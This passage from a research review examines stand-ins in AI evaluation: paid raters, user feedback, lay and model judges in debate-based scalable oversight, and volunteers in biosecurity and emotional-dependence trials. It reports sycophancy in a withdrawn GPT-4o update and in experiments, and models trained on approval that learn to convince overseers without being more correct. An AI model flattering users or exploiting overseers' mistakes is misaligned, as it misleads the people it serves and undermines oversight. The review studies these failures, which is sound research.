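The majority labels are almost identical in the two cases, so a developer who keeps only those labels can't tell the cases apart. If a fifth of the chatbot's users practise the religion, these labels would train the chatbot to treat jokes that offend all of them as acceptable. More raters would reduce the effect of careless clicking, but the minority would still be outvoted, by 800 to 200 instead of 8 to 2.

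Researchers can separate the two cases by keeping each person's answers and asking some questions twice. The religious raters would give the same answers again, while the careless raters would repeat an answer only 68% of the time. Removing raters who often disagree with the majority would make the problem worse, because it would remove the two people who object consistently. Aroyo and colleagues instead removed 19 raters for signs of poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. They acknowledge that they still can't fully separate sincere disagreement from error.

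Vague questions are another source of disagreement. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) asked experts to judge supportive messages written by people. On the same scale from chance to perfect agreement, the experts' agreement was typically 0.76 on whether a reply explored the other person's feelings, but only 0.29 on whether it communicated an understanding of them. Recruiting different raters won't help much if even experts can't agree on what a question means.

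Some disagreements are consistent and matter for safety. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), a study in urban India, more educated participants tended to prefer a chatbot that refused to prescribe medicine, while less educated participants tended to prefer the other chatbot. Several people explained that a consultation without a prescription had little value. A pool with too many graduates, like the Prolific sample that Tang and colleagues recruited, could therefore mislead a developer about which chatbot most patients would choose, though it might still favour the safer one.

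### Feedback from deployed users

Developers can avoid some of these problems by using feedback from deployed users. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would react to a message with a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained on hearts, the reward model's average score closely tracked the change in heart reactions among real users (correlation 0.95).

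They then added this score to the chatbot's training and ran an A/B test, which randomly gives users different versions of a product. Heart reactions rose by 9.7% with a small weight on the score and by 28% with a larger one. But the helpfulness and safety scores fell, and too much weight on hearts could make the model repeat endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users also rarely rewarded refusals, so the reward model penalised justified refusals.

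Users left hearts on only about 0.1% of messages. At that rate, a 28% increase is about three more hearts per 10,000 messages, which is little evidence of what people thought of the rest. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports similar problems with thumbs-up ratings on another chatbot. Users often ignored a useful clarifying question and rewarded the final answer, so a model trained on their reactions favoured long answers over asking questions. They also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery was common. Such feedback comes from the right population, but a click may be a poor measure of whether a reply was good.

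### OpenAI's withdrawn update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

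The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy under control, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not report how much each change contributed.

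Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some internal expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company gave the favourable results from users more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

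The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the mistake to relying too much on short-term feedback, and points out that a single default personality can't suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

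The A/B tests used real users and real conversations, and most stand-in studies have neither. They failed because they measured whether people liked the model, and OpenAI treated that as evidence that the model was good for them. The company has since committed to blocking releases over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good.

### Experiments on flattering AI

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether people like flattery that makes their judgement worse. They ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where online commenters had judged their side to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot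 for eight rounds.

After the live conversations, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot felt 25% more in the right than those who had talked to the critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Across the three experiments, participants rated the flattering replies as 9% to 15% better. They also trusted the source more and were more likely to want to use it again.

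These results have two limitations. The comparison chatbot criticized what people had done, so the experiments measure the difference between praise and criticism rather than between praise and a neutral response. In the live conversations, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. However, flattery also increased people's confidence in the imagined disputes, which did have an outside verdict.

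In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without being told which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to choose it because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice.

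In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to use one of the three chatbots, or none, for three weeks. After individual sessions, users of the flattering chatbot found the conversation more helpful and felt better than users of the neutral one. But over the three weeks they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference was small and the measure exploratory, and they spent no less time with other people. Still, ratings collected after each conversation would have favoured the flattering chatbot without showing this possible drop in social satisfaction.

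Data from users of deployed models support this. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for cases that could distort a person's beliefs or lead them to hand over important personal decisions. Among conversations with user feedback, those with a moderate or severe risk of this received more thumbs-up ratings than usual. Some users who had sent messages written by Claude later regretted it because the words did not feel like their own. Training on preferences can strengthen the pattern. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that such training made models more flattering, which people rewarded in short-term ratings.

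### Two targets for a rater pool

A rater pool can be valid for judging what users reward now but not what is good for them, or the reverse. The Prolific raters who found the friend and therapist roles equally helpful may have predicted users' opinions correctly, but their ratings were a poor way to find out which role reinforced people's existing views.

A developer can test whether paid raters predict users' reactions by having them rank several versions of a chatbot and comparing the ranking with the results of an A/B test. Testing whether raters can judge what is good for users requires a later outcome, such as whether people repaired a friendship or regretted following the chatbot's advice. Experts may predict such outcomes better, but their predictions need the same test, since GPT-4o's testers sensed a problem but did not identify it.

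One objection is that developers should not decide what is good for other people. Sharma and colleagues accept that high ratings for such conversations could reflect a lasting human desire to defer to others. Asking users again after they have lived with the consequences partly answers the objection, because it relies on their judgement rather than the developer's.

In the debt example, 70% of the raters preferred the reply that recommended a counsellor, while 60% of users preferred reassurance. The raters were wrong about what users would reward. They would still have been right about what was good for users if the developer had followed up three months later and found that people who got the counsellor reply had missed fewer payments and were glad of the advice.

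## Using lay people or models in place of expert overseers

Research on scalable oversight concerns experts checking AI systems more capable than themselves, including systems that nobody has built yet. These experts are harder to find than the existing users whom paid raters stand in for. Because researchers can't use future models, they use weaker judges in place of experts.

### How a lay judge represents a future expert

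The sandwiching design described earlier needs judges who know less than the model. Researchers can recruit people who lack the relevant knowledge, as Bowman and colleagues did with specialised exam questions, or they can withhold the knowledge from judges. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) withheld it in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, where judges answered questions about science-fiction stories and were non-experts only because they could not read the text. Two copies of a model that had the full text argued for different answers, and software marked which of their quotations were genuine.

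This is a version of debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way to oversee powerful AI. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, so that a judge who couldn't answer a question alone could still tell which side was right. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

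To apply the results to expert overseers, researchers have to assume that a lay judge facing today's model resembles an expert facing a stronger one. In its simplest form, the assumption is that only the gap in ability matters:

$$A(j,m)=f(m-j)$$

Here $A$ is the accuracy of a judge with ability $j$ who oversees a model with ability $m$. A lay judge with ability 20 overseeing a model with ability 50 would then be as accurate as an expert with ability 70 overseeing a model with ability 100.

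One reason to think lay people can stand in for expert judges is that neither can work out the answer alone, so both have to decide how far to trust an argument. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole social science research project, whose full output even an expert would find very difficult to judge directly. Experts may also share some of lay people's biases. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Confirmation bias* that even highly trained overseers may assume a model is competent, on the reasoning that nobody would otherwise pay them to evaluate it.

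But withholding a story creates a different kind of ignorance from the one experts will face. A judge who hasn't read the story can understand the decisive sentence as soon as a debater quotes it, but a mathematician checking a proof built on unfamiliar ideas may see every line and still miss the mistake. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) make a similar criticism in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, because they expect future systems to exceed people in reasoning and creativity as well as in access to information.

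Experts also know what to ask for. When the human judges in Khan and colleagues' study chose the wrong answer after questioning a single adviser, 74% of the errors involved failing to get key evidence from the adviser. A physician questioning a model about a diagnosis might notice that it had left out an important test result. But experts may also hold firm beliefs that a good argument ought to change, while the judges had no beliefs about the plot of an obscure story. Lay judges could therefore make an oversight method look either worse or better than it would with experts.

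### Early experiments with lay judges

The first debate experiments of this kind used people as both debaters and judges. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and two-turn debates about long stories. Neither significantly improved the judges' accuracy, according to Kenton and colleagues. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people, but not when GPT-4 replaced them. When a study finds no benefit from debate, the reason may therefore lie with its debaters more than its judges.

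Bowman and colleagues let people chat with a model however they liked while answering questions. One group answered exam questions, and another answered questions about a story of about 5,000 words that they had only five minutes to read. People with the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The results come from only eight people. The researchers marked the answers with an existing key, so no experts took part. The study showed that lay people could get more out of a model than it gave when asked directly, but it did not compare them with the experts they stood in for.

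Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the exam data and found that people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This suggests that cross-examining the model wasn't the source of the participants' success. They may simply have answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers on the rest.

This strategy can work surprisingly well. Suppose that people know the answers to 40% of the questions and guess among four options on the rest. Alone, they will score

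$$0.40+0.60\times0.25=55\%$$

Suppose also that the model answers 70% of questions correctly, whether or not the person knows the answer. Somebody who copies the model only when they don't know the answer will score

$$0.40+0.60\times0.70=82\%$$

This is 12 points better than the model alone, although the person hasn't checked anything the model wrote. If a stronger model could correctly answer every question the person could, copying all its answers would do just as well, and the advantage would disappear. This could happen to an expert working with a much stronger model.

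Training can make the overseer's job harder. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported that training language models on human approval made them better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at the tasks. A model trained this way could learn to exploit the mistakes of the people whose approval it was trained on. Lay people make mistakes that experts would not, and an experiment with lay judges would not reveal which mistakes a model could learn to exploit in experts.

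### Confirmation bias

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They chose questions on which participants would have little knowledge that the model lacked, and told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always.

In the first experiment, 192 people from Prolific each discussed four questions with a model whose initial answers were right 75% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, so they would have done better by accepting all of the model's initial answers. Half of them had also read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This didn't improve their overall accuracy, but they did better than the others on questions where the model was wrong.

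The second experiment gave people much more time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, showed them GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, and asked them to spend about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them. A separate group of ten people who did the research without any AI help also scored 73%.

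After their research, the freelancers were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This was true even of those who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. Finding that some claims in an answer were true may have made people trust the rest of it.

In the same experiment, professional experience in medicine or law did not significantly predict how well people did. This is weak evidence that experts would do no better, because only 16 of the 116 people reported medical experience, which could include being a medical student. The analysis also estimated the effect of medical experience across all the questions, most of which had nothing to do with medicine, so a physician could have done much better on the medical questions without the analysis detecting it. The judges in the debate experiments were also lay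 people, so none of this work directly shows how experts perform.

### People and models as judges of the same debates

Even lay judges are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. Khan and colleagues compared the two. Their main human experiment collected 953 judgements on 47 questions from 21 trained people, and their strongest model judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have long since overtaken. Their results were:

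| | Human judges | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Debate compared with single adviser | +10 points | +22 points |
| Debate compared with no help | +28 points | +28 points |

The ranking is the same for people and the model, but testing only the model would have overestimated debate's advantage over a single adviser by more than a factor of two.

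The table also shows that the discrepancy comes from the effect of a single adviser, who raised people's accuracy by 18 points and the model's by only 6. Debate raised both by the same amount compared with no help, but this match may be partly luck, since people's unaided score came from a separate experiment with 24 questions.

Replacing the adviser with a debate reduced errors by a little under half for both people (from 22% to 12%) and the model (from 46% to 24%). If this pattern were reliable, researchers could predict the effect of debate on people quite well by applying the model's proportional reduction to people's error rate with an adviser. One study can't establish that the pattern is reliable, and researchers would still need human judges to measure the starting error rate.

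Other results from the study carried over less well from model judges to human judges. Khan and colleagues used model judges to rate debaters on a scale like the one used for chess players. A version of GPT-3.5 scored 139 points below a version of Claude 2.1, which scored only 62 points below their best GPT-4 Turbo debater. Human judges, however, were about equally accurate with the two weaker debaters and clearly more accurate with GPT-4 Turbo. Khan and colleagues concluded that different things persuade people and models. Somebody who uses model judges to choose a debater for human overseers could therefore pick one whose higher rating doesn't make the overseers more accurate.

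After debates, people also tended to be underconfident, while the model was overconfident. If a company sent uncertain cases to a second reviewer, a confidence threshold chosen using model judges would probably be wrong for people. Combining several verdicts on the same question made human judges more accurate with both debate and a single adviser, but it made the model more accurate only with debate and slightly less accurate with an adviser.

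A model can match people's overall accuracy without making the same decisions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people judged claims about COVID-19 with 70.1% accuracy after a debate, and GPT-4o with no assigned persona scored 69.8%, but GPT-4o agreed with the human judge on only 67.9% of the claims. Two judges with these accuracies whose mistakes were independent would agree about 58% of the time, so the model was only moderately useful for predicting which claims would mislead people. Giving it particular judges' demographic profiles and beliefs did not improve agreement after debates.

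Newer models also know too much to be good stand-ins for lay judges. The people in Carro and colleagues' study started with 41.3% accuracy on questions about obscure technologies, but five commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, started with between 85% and 93%. These models had little to learn from a debate, and only GPT-5.2 improved significantly.

Carro and colleagues tried to correct for this by instructing models to hold either a true or a false belief about each technology, which brought their average accuracy down to about 50%. The effect of debate on accuracy then ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 10, depending on the model. The loss was in Claude Sonnet 4, which debate tended to push further towards whichever belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with a false one. Its average before debate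 was roughly that of an uninformed person only because it combined these two extremes.

### How often the adviser is wrong

Even with human judges, debate's advantage over a single adviser depends on how often the adviser is wrong. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the overseer of a released system is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. This resembles consultancy, except that a model worth releasing should be right much more than half the time.

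The COVID-19 study shows how much this could matter. People scored 60.0% after questioning a single adviser, 10 points less than after a debate. Its detailed results imply that they were right 84% of the time when the adviser was right, and 37% of the time when it was wrong. If the adviser is right with probability $q$, and people respond to good and bad advice as they did in the study, their accuracy will be

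$$0.84q+0.37(1-q)$$

With an adviser that is right 90% of the time, people would score about 79%, well above their score after debates. The two methods would be equally accurate at a $q$ of about 70%. People might also trust an adviser more if they knew it was usually right, which would raise their scores when it was right and lower them when it was wrong.

This doesn't mean that a company should prefer a single adviser, because oversight is most valuable when the model is wrong, and people with a wrong adviser reached the correct answer only 37% of the time. But by this calculation, whether debate beats consultancy depends on how often the advice is bad. A fairer comparison lets the adviser choose which answer to defend. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which an oversight method had helped human judges more than a modern model used in this way.

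### What studies with only model judges show

Some researchers use model judges because models are the judges they want to study. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether weaker models could provide accurate rewards for training stronger ones. That claim was about weaker models, so the study needed no human judges. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, explicitly used models in place of people to save money and time.

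The savings from using models instead of people allowed Kenton and colleagues to run a much broader study. They tested debate on nine kinds of task, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, using about five million model calls. Debate beat a single adviser on every task when the researchers chose which answer the adviser argued for. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the judge couldn't see a relevant text, but made little or no difference on most other tasks.

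Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judges' training may explain some of these disappointing results. Developers train models to answer questions directly, so the models may be unfamiliar with judging debates. People are educated differently, so a method that doesn't help a model might still help a person. Carro and colleagues' results support this, since people gained from debates that didn't depend on a hidden text while most of the models did not. A researcher who used model judges to screen oversight methods could therefore discard one that works for people.

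Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose its answer. Wrong answers then convinced the model judge as easily as right ones. Adding an opponent helped the judge reject wrong answers but made it somewhat less likely to accept right ones. Recchia and colleagues' first experiment partly tested whether this applies to people. Arguments for both sides helped people when the model was wrong, as they had helped the model judge, but caused no comparable loss when the model was right.

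Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation of when debate works that researchers could test on human judges. In their debates about computer code and visual puzzles, one model proposed a solution and another, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution. The critic helped in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic wrote without checking it.

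With only five pairings, this explanation is tentative. It also doesn't establish how often people would check an objection, which could depend on their expertise. If a critic claims that a program fails on a particular input, a programmer can run the program, while a lay judge may have to trust the critic. A model judge that checks code well might resemble the programmer, so researchers might learn little from it about the lay judge. Before relying on model judges, researchers could give a few people from the target population the same objections, some of them false, and record how many they check.

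A study of this kind could also test the assumption that only the gap in ability matters. Suppose lay people answer 55% of a set of basic medical questions correctly and a weak model answers 75%. Researchers could write harder questions on which physicians score 55% and a stronger model scores 75%, then randomly assign half of each group to see a debate and the other half to question a single adviser. If debate helped lay people by 10 points but did nothing for physicians, the size of the gap would not reliably predict how well oversight works. If the study included few physicians, the estimate for them would be imprecise, but it would at least come from experts overseeing a model that knew more than they did.

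## Studying people who cannot be recruited

Researchers can usually recruit physicians for an oversight study if they pay enough, but people planning an attack don't answer advertisements at any price. Researchers can't ethically give a suicidal person an experimental chatbot to see what happens. They usually need a parent's permission to study a child, which rules out children who hide their chatbot use from their parents. Studies of these groups have to rely on volunteers who lack the trait that matters most, or on records of what people typed.

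### Volunteers in place of attackers

In an uplift trial like that of Hong and colleagues, chance decides which novices get AI help. Everyone normally keeps the internet, because an attacker would have it too. The task is also a stand-in for part of an attack. The non-profit that ran the trial used only low-risk biological materials, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

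The trial found no significant difference among 153 novices, but only 4 of 77 with LLMs and 5 of 76 with the internet alone completed the core tasks. Two more successes would have put the LLM group ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with LLMs and 19% without, so the trial was much less sensitive than they intended. At the internet-only group's actual success rate, it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the LLM group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet-only group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

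Other measures suggest that the LLMs helped a little. The LLM group did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis, they estimated that LLMs multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices like these, but it does little to rule out a smaller one.

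To get from volunteers to attackers, it helps to separate how many people attempt an attack, $N$, from the probability that an attempt succeeds, $p$. If the subscript 1 means that AI is available and 0 that it isn't, the expected number of successful attacks changes by a factor of

$$\frac{N_1p_1}{N_0p_0}=\frac{N_1}{N_0}\times\frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

An uplift trial estimates the second ratio, but only for its volunteers. It can't estimate the first because the researchers assign the task to everyone. If a chatbot makes an attack look feasible to people who would otherwise never have tried, the trial will miss that effect.

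Forecasters seem to make a large allowance for the gap between volunteers and attackers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. One reason could be that such outbreaks can also start with accidents, which have little to do with novices. The forecasts moved closer together after respondents saw the wet lab trial's results and each other's answers, but seeing each other's answers may have brought them closer without making them more accurate.

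### Motivation, time and skill

Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol, but 25 of the 153 left early or missed too many sessions. Among the 128 who kept attending, the LLM group's lead on one task grew from 14 to 17 percentage points and became statistically significant. The larger lead could mean that determined people gain more from AI, or it could reflect other differences between the two groups of regular attenders, since people decided whether to keep attending after they knew which group they were in. Attending paid sessions is also a weak proxy for wanting to hurt somebody.

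An attacker could also work for longer than eight weeks, study at home and ask other people for help, none of which the trial allowed. These limits could bias the estimate of uplift in either direction. On the task just mentioned, the LLM group succeeded about six days sooner. If AI mainly saves time, the internet-only group would catch up in a longer trial and the gap would shrink, but the gap would grow if AI gets people past a problem that would otherwise have stopped them for good. In other respects the volunteers had it easier than an attacker would. They had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. The LLMs they used also ran without the safety classifiers that are meant to block dangerous requests.

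METR points out that the result of an uplift trial also depends on both what the model can do and how well participants use it. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using LLMs, yet 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Telling participants to use the LLMs more might not have changed much, because people who used them more did no better on the one task with enough successes to analyse.

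Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which used tasks done entirely on a computer. Their 57 novices were 4.16 times as accurate with LLMs as with the internet alone, and with LLMs they beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. But LLMs working alone often beat the novices who were using them. An attacker who learned to interfere less with the LLM might therefore do better than the volunteers.

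Averaging the two studies would be a mistake. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests and physical laboratories. Both results can easily be right, because a model may be excellent at answering questions and still not be much help to someone doing the laboratory work.

Hong and colleagues' result may also be out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice. Newer models no longer made several of the most consequential mistakes and handled badly written prompts much better. Participants were therefore held back by bad advice as well as a lack of hands-on skill, and a trial of current models with similar volunteers could find more uplift. METR proposes running large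 trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers run on every model. This works only if a developer can strengthen a model's safeguards after release, which is impossible once anyone can download the model and remove them.

### Which attacker the volunteers represent

Even a perfect trial of novices would describe only one kind of attacker. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) distinguishes lone actors from organised groups, insiders and states. Groups can pool their skills, and insiders can get around checks that would stop an outsider. States may gain less in relative terms because they already have more expertise, but a small improvement could matter more in their hands. The review recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind of user.

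Few studies include anyone except novices. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an OpenAI study from 2024 in which half of the 100 participants were experts. But two of the laboratory studies it lists had only 8 and 10 participants. METR expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder, since such teams are difficult to recruit and success at novel research is difficult to define.

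Developers nevertheless use small trials of novices when deciding whether to release a model. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection had a contractor recruit people without a scientific or technical education to represent "novice threat actors". The participants planned a dangerous project on paper with help from either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. The report acknowledges that the sample was small, that the result was not statistically significant and that one participant was an extreme outlier, but it concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a small study that finds no clear difference between two models can't rule out a large difference, and both models could help a great deal compared with no AI at all.

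### Emotional dependence

Trials of emotional dependence have the opposite problem from misuse trials. Any adult can become attached to a chatbot, so volunteers are a reasonable sample of the people at some risk, but the people at most risk are hard to recruit because researchers try hardest not to harm them.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned 2,026 UK adults to one of five versions of the same model. The researchers had adjusted the model's internal activity so that the versions ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about their emotions and personal lives or about government policy.

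At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Over the weeks, participants became more attached and felt sadder about conversations ending, especially with the warm versions. Warmth had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health after a month.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependency. It appeared in 23% of participants, and for every 23 people given a warm version rather than a cold one, one additional person showed it. The pattern is common enough to measure with 2,000 volunteers, but it was found in questionnaire answers, and most people who show it may never be harmed.

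The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a similar trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned whether they typed or spoke to it and what kind of topic they discussed. People who spent longer with it each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable at the end of the study, even after adjusting for their levels at the start.

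The trial can't show that heavy use caused this, because participants chose how long to continue after the first five minutes, and someone having a bad month may talk to a chatbot more. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues can't tell whether ChatGPT or the time of year caused the drop.

### Who is missing from the volunteers

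Participants in the ChatGPT trial used it for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the required minimum, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. About 72% had never used a companion chatbot, a product designed to act as a friend or partner. Those who had used one ended the study more dependent on ChatGPT than those who had not, so a sample with more of them would probably have shown more dependence.

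In a companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million real conversations to look for emotional signs such as loneliness or affection towards the chatbot. They compared randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. A small number of people produced a disproportionate share of the emotional signs. If the users of concern are the most intense 1 in 1,000, a random sample of 981 people will contain about one of them.

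Both trials also left out children. Kirk and colleagues cite reports that as many as 70% of American teenagers have used AI companions, but their own participants were all adults recruited through Prolific. They matched their sample to the census on age, gender and race, but this does not ensure the right proportion of people with psychosis or a recent bereavement. Reweighting cannot make the sample represent teenagers, since it contained none. Adults in crisis could have joined, but they are unlikely to sign up for a month of daily surveys or pass the attention checks.

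The 2,000 participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial could press a "Report Harm" button during any conversation, and they used it only for technical problems. This is reassuring about their welfare, but someone who is becoming dependent on a chatbot may not see that dependence as harm. Kirk and colleagues also caution that their general sample does not rule out serious harm to vulnerable users.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

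Even a perfectly representative sample can easily contain no cases of a rare harm. If a chatbot seriously harms 1 user in 10,000, the probability that a trial of 2,000 people includes no case is

$$(1-0.0001)^{2000}\approx0.82$$

At that rate, a service with 1.2 billion weekly users would have about 120,000 cases, but the trial would most likely find none. Its researchers could then truthfully report that no participant was seriously harmed.

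Finding no cases does set an upper limit on the rate. With $n$ participants, the true rate is probably below about $3/n$, because a higher rate would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time. For 2,000 participants, the limit is 1 in 667, which would still allow 1.8 million cases on the same service.

If a serious harm affects 1 in 10,000 people, a trial would need about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of including even one case. One case would prove little, because some people become seriously unwell without using a chatbot. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a chatbot doubled the rate to 2 in 10,000, researchers would need roughly 235,000 people in each group.

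Researchers would need far fewer participants if they knew who was at risk. If all the harm fell on 1% of users, and 1 in 100 of those users suffered it, the overall rate would be only 1 in 10,000, but a study of 300 people from the vulnerable group would have a 95% chance of including a case. However, an ethics committee would be least willing to expose these people. The usual compromise is to study a milder outcome, such as sadness when conversations end, in ordinary volunteers. This is useful only if the milder outcome predicts the serious one, and researchers can't establish that from a trial with no serious cases.

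### What usage logs add

Companies with deployed chatbots already have records of the people whom trials miss. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated how many of its users showed signs of distress in a given week:

| Sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | Expected number among 2,000 users | Number among 1.2 billion users |
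|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 1.4 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 3 | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 3 | 1.8 million |

The last two columns apply OpenAI's percentages to a sample the size of Kirk and colleagues' and to the service in the example above. Some users appear in more than one row. No trial could have produced these estimates, which show that many people in serious distress use chatbots.

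The estimates depend heavily on the classifiers that label the conversations. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 630 people correctly and 999 wrongly, so the company would report a rate of 0.16%, more than twice the true rate of 0.07%. Classifiers can also miss serious content. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes cases in which ChatGPT failed to block content, usually because a classifier had rated it as less serious than it was.

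Even a perfect classifier would detect only what people typed. Somebody can plan suicide without mentioning it to a chatbot, and a log rarely shows what happened after the conversation ended. A distressed user who stops writing may have recovered or may be in hospital. Logs also can't show whether the chatbot made anyone worse. People in distress may turn to ChatGPT because it is available at three in the morning, so a rate of 0.15% would have to be compared with the rate among similar people who don't use it.

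Surveys of users can fill some of these gaps, but the respondents are again volunteers. Phang and colleagues surveyed people about their relationship with ChatGPT and linked the 4,076 replies to usage records. Users could ignore the invitation, and it appeared only on the website, even though the voice mode under study had at first been available only on phones.

Logs become much more informative when a company combines them with an A/B test. It could give half of its users a new safeguard for a month, which would easily provide the 235,000 people per group that researchers can't afford to recruit. OpenAI's published figures don't come from such a comparison. The company estimated that an update to GPT-5 cut unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%, but this estimate describes the model's behaviour rather than what happened to users.

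A randomised comparison of distress signals would come closer, though it could also mislead. If the new safeguard responds to every mention of suicide with a helpline number, some users may stop mentioning it. Distress signals would then fall in the group with the safeguard, even if nobody in that group felt better.

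## Using language models as survey and experiment participants

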